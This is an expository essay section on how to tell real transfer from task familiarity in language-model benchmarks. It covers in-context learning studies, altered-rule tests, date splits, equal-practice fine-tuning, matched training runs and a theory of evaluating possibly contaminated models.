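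In ten dimensions, a region that reaches 120° out of a possible 180° contains about 94% of all rules, far more than two thirds, because most directions lie close to a right angle from any given one. A region that reaches 135° contains over 99%. The transfer was real, because the opposite rule was about 60° away from anything in training, but it required training on nearly the whole space.

Goddard and colleagues found that narrow training also has an advantage. When the prompt contained few examples, the specialised models beat ordinary least squares, a standard general method, on rules from their own region. The models that generalised everywhere performed much like least squares. On a benchmark drawn from the narrow region, the specialised models would have scored higher than the general ones.

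### Choosing between familiar functions

All these rules were linear. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained 9.5-million-parameter transformers on several families of functions, alone or in mixtures, then gave them examples from inside and outside those families.

One mixture combined dense linear functions, in which all 20 inputs affect the result, with sparse ones, in which only two do. Given 16 examples, a model trained on both families did about as well on each as a model trained on that family alone. It therefore identified the right family with almost no loss of accuracy. Models trained on only one family did badly on the other.

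Another mixture contained straight lines and cosine waves. The model fitted either kind well but had not learned to combine them. When the researchers added a line and a wave together, its predictions became erratic unless one of the two dominated. The models also failed on waves of extreme frequency, though they coped with fairly rare ones. The training frequencies averaged 1, and fewer than one training sequence in ten million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

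Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data covers than on any general ability to learn. The regression results fit this conclusion. Goddard's models generalised to new linear rules only after being trained on most of the possible linear rules, and the line-plus-wave functions belonged to no family in the training data.

Adding stranger tasks to the training data involves a trade-off, however. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that making extreme tasks relatively common helps a model pick the right task after a shift but makes it generalise worse, especially when data is scarce.

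### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

Researchers can't choose a large language model's training data, but they can change the labels in its prompt. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones. They tested six models, the largest being GPT-3, on 26 datasets, extracting answers from each model in two ways. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

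Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. The models evidently used the examples to identify the kind of text to expect and the possible answers, but had learned how to match texts to answers mostly in training.

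This is strong evidence of recognition, but only on familiar tasks. Detecting hate speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another are common exercises, so a model has little need to learn them from 16 examples. The experiment couldn't show how the same models would handle a task they had never seen.

Flipped labels are a harder test because recognition leads to the wrong answer. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) compared several model families on tasks with two possible labels and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows flipped examples should score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal examples to 22.5% with every label flipped, so it mostly followed the prompt. Small models hardly changed their answers. GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing, which helps explain why Min and colleagues,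 whose largest model was GPT-3, saw so little effect.

The same paper found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, made it harder for models to follow flipped labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% accuracy with flipped labels, whereas its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below 50%. But the tuned models were better at learning new names for categories, with higher accuracy when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar".

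Pan and colleagues also used meaningless labels on 16 datasets, reassigning them for each prompt. Accuracy with random labels, which allow only recognition, stayed much the same regardless of model size or number of examples, but accuracy with meaningless labels, which require some learning, rose with both. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with meaningless labels as with normal ones.

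This example shows less generalisation than it may seem to. Once a model has recognised that the examples sort reviews by opinion, it only has to work out whether "foo" means good or bad, which is one bit of information. It learned the difficult part, telling a good review from a bad one, in training. In terms of Chollet's formula, the model has very little of the solution left to work out from the prompt.

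In-context learning doesn't fully displace what the model knew before. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon models and found that they usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal labels.

Later work supports treating recognition and learning as distinct. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that models in which they compete more are worse at in-context learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traced the two abilities to different attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Switching off the recognition heads made recognition collapse, while switching off the learning heads mainly made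 the model choose the wrong label from the right set.

### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

To translate a language it has never read, a model needs much more than one bit of information from the prompt. Kalamang is a newly documented language with almost no presence on the web. The benchmark *Machine Translation from One Book* gave language models a 500-page Kalamang grammar and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. The models partly succeeded, which suggested that they could learn a language by reading a description of it.

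A grammar book contains explanations and example sentences with translations, and either could be what helps a model translate. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split the book into those two parts and gave each to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the characters and words match a reference translation.

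| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Example sentences and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The same sentences, tidied up, with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the examples, though they make up less than a fifth of the book. Adding the explanations made no difference to translation into English. It improved translation from English by 3.6 points, or by 0.7 points compared with the tidied version.

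Aycock and colleagues then measured what share of the words in the test sentences appeared in each prompt. That share predicted the score well for every kind of material, so the small advantage of the whole book probably came from its extra vocabulary. Extra vocabulary may also be why the explanations alone helped, since they have to quote the words they describe. A small translation model fine-tuned on the book's sentences scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

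Gemini learned from its prompt, since its scores roughly tripled, but it learned mostly words and phrases. It already knew how to translate by matching a sentence against similar ones, and it applied that skill to new material. A student of linguistics could also apply a stated rule about word order to a sentence unlike any in the book. The experiment found no evidence that Gemini did this when translating.

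Adding a long list of grammatical features of Kalamang and English to the example sentences did help a little with other tasks, such as telling a real sentence from a scrambled one, so the model could make some use of grammar. Each test had only about 100 sentences, and Gemini 1.5 Flash is an inexpensive model from 2024, so its failure to use the explanations is weak evidence of what a current reasoning model would do with the same book.

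### Invented laws and unfamiliar manuals

More recent tests use a wider range of new material. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) describes datasets whose facts were isolated from the models' original training data. Researchers gave models the same information either in the prompt or through further training, then tested them on conclusions that follow from it. In some cases the models generalised better from the prompt, so a model can draw inferences from new facts in its prompt that it fails to draw after training on them.

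In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much less encouraging result. Their benchmark has 1,899 tasks based on 500 long texts. Experts invented the content, altered real material or chose very obscure sources. One text sets out the legal system of a fictional country, and the model has to decide cases under it. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

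Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so the answers weren't already in its weights. This control works well for facts, but it doesn't show that the *kind* of task was new, because a model trained on thousands of real court rulings can apply a statute before it is given an imaginary one.

The low scores don't necessarily mean that models fail to learn, either. Dou and colleagues check each answer against 16.6 requirements on average. If missing any one of them fails the task, a model that meets each requirement 92% of the time, independently, would solve only a quarter of the tasks. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that the user's question left 76.7% of the requirements unstated, but 95.5% could be traced to the accompanying text, as local rules, formats or conditions for a complete answer. Twelve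 methods for searching the text or checking the answer helped little. Many failures thus came from not noticing that a rule applied, which is a real weakness but different from being unable to understand the rule.

In CL-bench, models did worst, at 11.8%, on tasks where they had to find a pattern in experimental data or reason about a simulated environment. They did better where the text stated the rules. In the Kalamang test, by contrast, the grammar book's examples were more useful than its explanations. The two results are compatible, because a model can reuse words directly from a Kalamang sentence but has to work out the law behind a table of measurements before it can use the table. The data-heavy texts were also the longest, which may account for part of their difficulty.

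### Agents that meet the same pattern again

An agent handling support tickets or software bugs meets many related tasks in a row, and could get better at them by noticing what they share. In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) built seven text games to measure this. The agent plays ten rounds linked by a hidden pattern. Its weights don't change, but its prompt includes the record of earlier rounds.

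In the simplest game, the agent has to find a number between 1 and 1,000, and after each guess it learns whether the target is higher or lower. Halving the range each time takes up to ten guesses. In one series, though, the target was always 592, 781 or 926. An agent that noticed this could guess 781 first and never need more than two guesses.

Mittal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the prompt didn't mention a pattern, all three models kept returning to the middle of the range each round. When told there might be a pattern, they sometimes found it but failed to use it. In a game with a range of 365 to 10,365, Gemini's output before the tenth round included the observation that every previous number had been between 1,461 and 2,278, but it then started with 5,365, the midpoint of the range. A full description of the pattern sometimes made things worse,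 because the models overapplied it and broke the rules of the game.

Starting from the middle is fairly reasonable for a player told only that the number lies between 1 and 1,000, so the first failure may reflect a tendency to treat each task separately rather than an inability to learn across tasks. Gemini's opening guess is harder to justify.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained one on single rounds and the other on whole series. They rewarded the second for its total over ten rounds, so it gained by using early rounds to do better in later ones. The table shows how much more reward the second version earned on average.

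| Test | Compared with the original model | Compared with training on single rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns from training | +99% | +39% |
| New patterns in the same games | +55% | +26% |
| Games left out of training | +14% | Not reported |

In a further experiment, one version played the early rounds and another took over with the full record. In the number game, the version trained on whole series had a small advantage in gathering useful information (1% to 17%) and a larger one in using it (13% to 30%).

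Training on such series is lookalike training for this benchmark, and its benefit shrank as the test became less like the training, as it did for the mathematics problems in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. The last row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can become a better player without learning from one round to the next. This happened on the number game, where the model that had trained only on other games got 20% more reward than the original but still did slightly worse in its final round than in its first. In the game based on choosing among job candidates, the equivalent model did improve over the series, and by more than the original.

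### Do small models' failures carry over to frontier models?

The label experiments used models that are now several generations old, and some of their conclusions have held up better than others. The claim that examples merely identify a familiar task was already too strong in 2023, when larger models began to follow flipped labels. But models are still influenced by earlier knowledge. CL-bench includes altered versions of real facts, and Dou and colleagues found that models often failed by ignoring the text they were given. The exact figures are probably out of date, since GPT-5.1 is older than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

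The function experiments raise a harder question, because they are the only ones in which the researchers knew everything the model had trained on. There are reasons to expect similar failures in larger models. Frontier models are also transformers that learn mainly by predicting text, and this training doesn't guarantee that they acquire a general method of learning. Their mistakes can also look like those in the function experiments. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 mistook unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games for Tetris or Frogger, they were fitting the nearest family they knew to something outside it.

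But a model trained on lines and waves has only two families to choose from, whereas web text contains an enormous variety of tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that training on a moderate number of rules was enough to produce a general method, and they suggest that language models may likewise solve many tasks quite unlike their training text. Yadlowsky and colleagues leave the question open. They tried to train a version of their model that handled numbers as tokens, as a language model does, but couldn't get it to learn properly. They also note that nobody knows what would count as a family of tasks in ordinary language, or as a mixture of two families.

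The small models were also handicapped by having to produce each prediction in one step. A reasoning model can write down the guess that a curve is a line plus a wave, check it against the examples and try again. With a suitable harness, it can also test its guesses by running code, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Such a system therefore probably wouldn't fail on combined functions as the small models did.

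The dependence on coverage is more likely to carry over, in a weaker form. Breaking an unfamiliar problem into steps lets a model solve problems less similar to its training data, but it must still be able to do each step. How much less similar they can be is hard to measure, because nobody can list the tasks in a web-sized training set as Goddard and colleagues could list directions on a sphere. If a frontier model solves a new puzzle from three examples, it may have learned the rule or recognised a similar puzzle from training. Testing it on familiar tasks with altered rules is one way to find out which.

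## Comparisons that separate transfer from familiarity

A model that scores 70% on a hidden test might solve between 10% and 70% of the kinds of task it hasn't practised. A second measurement can narrow that range if it differs from the first in only one way. Testers can change the task's rule, the date of the problems, the practice each model gets just before the test, or the tasks in its original training.

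### Changing the rule

*Reasoning or Reciting?* tested language models on 11 tasks with altered rules. An ordinary held-out test uses new questions under the usual rules, whereas an altered-rule test changes the rules but keeps the kind of question and the steps needed to answer it. One task was addition in unusual bases, such as base nine. Others used a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and guitars with one or two strings retuned.

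The researchers tested early-2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. The models usually did better than chance under the altered rules but much worse than under the normal ones. In arithmetic, some models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. When GPT-3.5 wrote programs to draw objects, 99% of the programs for upright drawings had valid syntax, compared with 62% for upside-down ones.

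A model might fail such a test because it overlooked the instruction, so each task came with an easier control. For base nine, the control was to give the number after a given one. The number after 18 is 20, and a model that answers 19 is still counting in base ten. GPT-4 usually passed these controls and still did worse on the main tasks, so its trouble was mostly with applying the rule.

The controls don't answer the objection that unusual rules may simply be harder. The researchers concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Base eleven has an extra digit to handle, and sums in base nine are slightly longer on average. For arithmetic, though, counting the carries gives a rough check. With random digits in base b, the units column carries with probability

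(b − 1) / 2b,

which is 44.4% in base nine, 45% in base ten and 46.9% in base sixteen. By this measure the bases are almost equally hard.

The ranking of the bases is stronger evidence, because familiarity explains it much better than difficulty does. All the models did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in nine and eleven, which hardly anyone uses. If difficulty explained the results, base sixteen should have been among the worst, because it needs six extra digits.

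The objection is stronger for other tasks, such as naming a particular note of a well-known tune in an unfamiliar key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, so a lower score could reflect the extra step.

Altered rules can also make a model look better than it is if the change is easy to undo. If a logic puzzle about dogs becomes one about headphones, a model can swap the word back and reuse what it remembers. A harness that runs code removes most of the difficulty of base-nine arithmetic, because Python can convert between bases.

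Developers can also train on the altered rule. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) trained a model on 4,480 multiplication problems in base seven, showing it each problem once. Its accuracy on held-out base-seven products rose by 66 percentage points. A fixed, public set of altered rules therefore loses its value in the same way as a public test set. Testers do better to pick new rules after the developer has finished training.

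The ordinary scores still have some value. For most tasks, the models that did best under normal rules also did best under altered ones, and the researchers took this as a sign that some of the skill transfers. The models they tested are long out of date. The false-rule test by Chen and colleagues suggests that the problem persisted in later models, but it used small ones and provides little evidence about current frontier models.

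### Using problems newer than the training data

LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, collects programming contest problems and records when each was published. A tester can then score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. These problems have the same source and scoring as the older ones, and only the date differs. If the dates are right, the model can't have memorised the new problems or their solutions.

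*Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites two earlier studies which found that models often did better on datasets that were already public when the models were trained than on newer ones. GSM1k, the set of newly written primary-school problems, was used to make the same kind of comparison.

A drop after the cutoff date doesn't always mean that a model had memorised the older problems, because contests may have become harder. A model with a later cutoff can serve as a control. Here are invented scores for two models:

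| | Problems from January to March | Problems from April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Model with training data up to March | 60% | 45% |
| Model with training data up to December | 62% | 56% |

Both periods are old for the second model, so its 6-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the later problems are. The first model dropped 15 points, which leaves 9 that could be due to familiarity. This assumes that harder problems affect both models equally. It also needs a lot of problems. With 200 in each period, the standard deviation of that 9-point estimate could be as large as

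√(4 × 0.25/200) ≈ 7 points,

so chance could easily produce the whole effect.

Even a precise result would concern only particular problems. A contest problem published yesterday may need the same shortest-route algorithm as hundreds of older ones, so it is hardly new to a model that has practised on those. In the example of the model that scores 70%, switching to fresh problems from the same contests would not change the share that are of familiar kinds. Date splits therefore detect contamination well but are almost no help in detecting training on lookalike problems.

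### Giving every model the same practice

If testers can't find out how much practice each model has had, they can give all of them plenty of practice and then compare them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tried this on 56 base models (models not tuned to follow instructions or chat) with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks, the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the primary-school arithmetic problems in GSM8K.

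Newer models tended to score higher, but some had also used more computation in training. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here, A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to train it, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are than older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

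At first the newer models' advantage, θ, was over 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage nearly vanished, and what remained was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some rose from chance-level scores to well above chance. Around late 2023 developers had begun to report mixing instructions and exam-like questions into their training data, so the newer models had probably already been trained on similar material.

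To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the larger old models and compared them with the unmodified originals. The copies had an advantage much like that of the newer models, and it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned both groups on the same material.

They also changed the format of the questions. On HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI), the model's answer is normally the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage on either benchmark in this format. They gained a large advantage when the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, and lost their advantage on MMLU when the researchers removed the lettered options. Newer models were therefore ahead on MMLU mainly because they had become better at answering multiple-choice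 questions, not necessarily because they had more knowledge. Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation, since a model that had learned the answers should have had some advantage in either format.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because practice on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach an older model a good deal of arithmetic as well as the format. If the older model then catches up with a newer one, the newer model's lead came from something such practice can teach, but that could still be a skill that carries over to other problems. Equal practice is most informative when a gap remains afterwards, because unequal preparation is then a poor explanation for it.

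Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, proposed a version for benchmarks without suitable training data. Their method trains each model by reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage trains the model on one question with a known answer, so that it learns the format. The second stage trains it on the test questions without their answers, and rewards each reply that agrees with the majority of the model's replies to the same question.

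Wang and Heckel applied the two-stage practice to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions of it that other researchers had trained further on reasoning. In published results, these versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. After the practice, the average gap was close to zero, although a model trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity rather than better reasoning.

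Wang and Heckel's evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The two-stage practice is reinforcement learning on mathematics, much like the training that produced several of the models they compare. If the original model catches up after similar training, that training may have improved both models. The 27-point gap also comes from scores in other papers, whereas Wang and Heckel measured the later gap themselves, so different test settings may account for part of the change in the gap. To check that the models weren't just fitting the test questions, they used half of the questions for practice, and the models scored nearly as well on the other half.

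The same study found that, in ordinary fine-tuning, one small model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points depending on which reasoning dataset supplied its 1,000 practice examples. Giving every model the same practice material can therefore favour models whose earlier training suits it.

### Hardt's case for trusting rankings

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *Training on the Test Task* (2024) with two other researchers, has also written a book on benchmarks. He considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Much of his answer is that benchmarks rank models better than they measure them. *Training on the Test Task* calls rankings "a crucial scientific export" of benchmarks.

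The best evidence that rankings are more stable than absolute scores comes from the image classifiers that kept nearly the same order on fresh pictures, although all their scores fell. Absolute scores depend on details such as which pictures the testers picked, and changing those details tends to move all the models' scores in the same direction.

That worked because nearly all the classifiers had trained on the same pictures. Language models train on different data, and their raw rankings are much less stable. After equal practice, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. On MMLU the average was 4.8 places and the maximum was 16. Hardt's position therefore supports ranking models after equal practice, but gives little support to ordinary leaderboards.

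According to Wang and Heckel, a later paper that Hardt co-wrote found that rankings on related benchmarks often disagreed when researchers tested models directly, but agreed much better after the models were trained on practice questions. A ranking that holds on several tests is less likely to be an accident of one, though the agreement may mostly reflect how much computation went into each model. Among the older models in the 2024 study, computation explained 63% of the variation in MMLU accuracy before practice and 95% after 64,000 practice questions.

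A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for a hospital to use. If the top three models solve 31%, 30% and 29% of unfamiliar cases, a perfectly reliable ranking will put the first model at the top even though it fails on 69% of them.

### Training with and without a class of tasks

The most direct way to measure transfer is to train the same model twice. One copy trains on a class of tasks, such as grid puzzles, and the other gets an equal amount of different material. The tester then gives both copies tests at increasing distances d from the grid puzzles and calculates

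effect(d) = score with the puzzles − score without them.

If the effect is large on similar puzzles but zero on everything else, the training taught a narrow skill, whereas a positive effect on distant tasks means that some of what the model learned transferred. The two copies of the model share the architecture, the amount of training and the test items, so these can't explain a difference. LeakScale used this design to study exposure to particular answers, and the small-model experiments on in-context learning used it to study exposure to families of functions.

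The two CLIP models described earlier, one trained with drawings and paintings and one without, are a good example at a larger scale. The photographs-only model scored 17.8% on drawings and paintings, which is an estimate of what transfer from photographs can achieve. Direct experience of drawings and paintings added about 22 points to the other model's score.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, used a cheaper relative of this design, in which researchers control only the last stage of training. They studied reward models, which predict which of two responses follows an instruction better. For each of 69 distribution shifts, they fine-tuned a model on a source dataset and tested it on a different target dataset. They also fine-tuned a model on up to 650 examples resembling the target, to estimate what the same base model could do with direct practice.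 If S is the score after training on the source, T the score after training on the target, and Z the score of simply choosing whichever response the base model finds more probable, then

elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T.

Suppose a model scores 70% on the target task before training (Z), 80% after training on the source task (S) and 90% after practising the target task directly (T). Source training brings the model to 89% of its direct-practice score, but it added only 10 points, or 11% of that score, because the model could already do most of the task.

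A reward model based on LLaMA-30B, an early open model, judged answers to US history questions with 84% accuracy (guessing would score 50%) after training only on Python programming. Clymer and colleagues warn against treating this as strong evidence of transfer, because their reward models usually preferred the response that was more probable as ordinary text, which works well when bad answers also read badly. The models did much worse on instructions designed to expose this habit. For example, they often failed when the instructions mentioned a $100 reward for answering wrongly, perhaps because a person on the internet would answer wrongly to get the money. Even the better training methods scored near or below chance on six of the 15 hardest shifts.

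Knowing how the training and test data differ doesn't guarantee a correct explanation of the score. The researchers knew exactly how Python differed from history, but the model could succeed on both with a rule that had little to do with following instructions. They also knew only what was in the fine-tuning data, and LLaMA had already been trained on a great deal of history.

Two studies from 2026 compare models before and after narrow training. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) fine-tuned language models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on several mixtures of decision tasks. Every mixture included sorting messages by what the user wanted, so the study has no model trained only on the other tasks. On Banking77, a test of this sorting skill, the smaller model gained 37 to 42 points and the larger one 4.9 to 7.7. Scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. The training was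 evidently narrow, but those two tests depend on facts that it didn't teach, so scores on them were unlikely to improve anyway.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B with a version that other researchers had tuned for questions about ageing and health.

| Test | Original model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions in the format used for tuning | 21.7% | 63.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 38.4% | 22.0% |
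| GSM8K | 70.0% | 6.6% |

The tuned model improved in the first row but collapsed on GSM8K, so the first row alone doesn't show that it became more capable. The drop on GSM8K is so large that the model may have stopped working through problems step by step, though the study doesn't establish the cause. According to the study, the comparison also can't isolate the effect of practising the format, because the two models differ in their data, in every weight and in how they produce an answer. A control model with the same amount of tuning on unrelated questions would have helped to isolate that effect.

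The result of matched runs applies to one model and one class of tasks, and a larger model might transfer more from the same training. Researchers also have to choose a measure of distance, and there is no agreed one outside simple cases such as directions in space.

### When the developer may have trained on the test

All of these comparisons need more than a model's answers to one fixed test. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks when those answers could be enough, even if the developer had trained on every item.

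In his setting an evaluator has n questions drawn from a distribution D, the correct answers, and the model's replies. The developer may have the same questions and answers, and may have built the model in any way at all. The evaluator has to estimate s, the model's average score over the whole of D. Talwar calls the score evaluable if some method of estimation has an error bound e(n) that shrinks to zero as n grows, where

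average over samples of [ largest |estimate − s| over all possible models ]

is, roughly, what e(n) bounds. (He states the limits on overestimates and underestimates separately.)

His central idea is a property he calls amenability. Let a(t) be the share of D that falls outside its t most common questions. D is amenable if a(t) goes to zero as t grows, and the faster it falls, the fewer questions an evaluator needs. For example, 10,000 different words made up nearly 93% of a 4.2-billion-word collection from Reddit, so someone could test a text-to-speech system on a fairly short list of words.

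Talwar proves that, leaving aside trivial cases, a score is evaluable in this setting if and only if D is amenable. The "only if" half has a simple proof. Two models could give the same replies to every test question, while on all other questions one is always right and the other always wrong. The evaluator has identical evidence about both, so it must give them the same estimate. If 40% of what users ask lies outside the test, the models' true scores differ by 40 points, and the estimate is at least 20 points off for one of them.

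For amenable distributions, contamination stops mattering once the test covers nearly everything that users ask. Talwar's example is a transit company's chatbot, which should give the right price for a monthly pass even if that question and its answer are all over the web. Similarly, a model that has memorised all 8,100 two-digit sums will get every one right. Such a test has to be larger, however: for an error of α, the evaluator needs a number of questions proportional to 1/α² if they are fresh, but roughly k/α² if the model may have seen them, where k is the number of different questions that matter. Any finite list of questions is technically amenable, but for a list such as all 50-digit sums, k is far too large for this to be useful.

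The evaluator can do better by putting further questions to the model, using fresh ones without an answer key. This works when the correct answers follow a rule from a known family. Suppose each question x is a string of zeros and ones, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd. For any other string r,

answer(x) = answer(x + r) + answer(r),

where + means adding each pair of digits and keeping 0 for an even result and 1 for an odd one. The evaluator can pick r at random, put x + r and r to the model, and combine the replies. Having memorised x doesn't help the model, because both questions look random. Repeating this with many values of r gives a corrected reply g(x). If f(x) is the model's direct reply, then

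error rate of f ≤ error rate of g + how often f and g disagree.

Since only a few rules in the family would fit all the old questions, the evaluator can measure the error of g on them, and can also measure the disagreement on fresh questions. Computer scientists call this procedure a self-corrector.

| What the evaluator has | When accurate evaluation is possible |
|---|---|
| Replies to questions the model may have seen | Only if a manageable number of questions covers nearly all of D |
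| The same, plus fresh questions without answers and the ability to query the model | For some families of rules that have a self-corrector |
| Fresh questions with answers | Always |

None of these settings requires the model's weights or its training data. But Talwar has self-correctors only for mathematical families such as the secret-position rule, and nobody has one for legal advice or grid puzzles. His negative result also assumes the worst possible model, whereas developers seldom build systems that are right on the test and wrong everywhere else. An old benchmark may therefore be fairly informative in practice, although we can't establish that from the test replies alone.

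Talwar also treats the distribution D as fixed and doesn't address whether a score measures something like reasoning. His results therefore concern contamination, and we can't use them to tell whether skill at one kind of task transfers to another.

### What a developer would have to disclose

| Comparison | What an outsider needs | What the developer would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Altered rules | Access to the model through its interface | Which tools the model can use, and whether training included altered versions of the task |
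| Newer problems | The same, plus dated problems | The last date of the data in every stage of training |
| Equal practice | The weights, or a service for fine-tuning the model | The number of parameters and the amount of training data, if the outsider wants to allow for computation |
| Matched training runs | Two models that differ only in the chosen tasks | The training data and method, or a second model trained without those tasks |

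Outsiders can already run altered-rule tests on closed models, but to interpret a good score they need to know whether the developer trained the model on the altered rule.

Date splits require a cutoff date for each stage of training, but companies often publish only one. A company may stop collecting web text in a given month and then spend another six months training on newer problems, including some generated by other models.

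Published overlap checks help too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared wording, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This is a good way to catch copies and close paraphrases, but readers could judge transfer better if developers also reported how many training tasks were of the same *kind* as the tasks in each benchmark.

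Testers can give open models equal practice without further permission, which is why both studies used them. A company with a closed model could offer fine-tuning on the tester's data, but the tester would have to hand over that data and trust the service to train every model properly.

Matched runs require the most from a developer. Training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive, but a company could start from the same intermediate version and repeat only the final stage of training, leaving out one class of tasks. It could give an outside tester temporary access to both models without publishing either, and the tester could choose the test items afterwards.

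The outsider would also need to help choose which tasks the developer leaves out. If a company removed the puzzles labelled "ARC" but kept a million other grid puzzles, models trained with and without the ARC puzzles would score about the same, and the company could present practice on grid puzzles as transfer. Similarly, removing near-copies of the test pictures from CLIP's training data left millions of other drawings and paintings in it.
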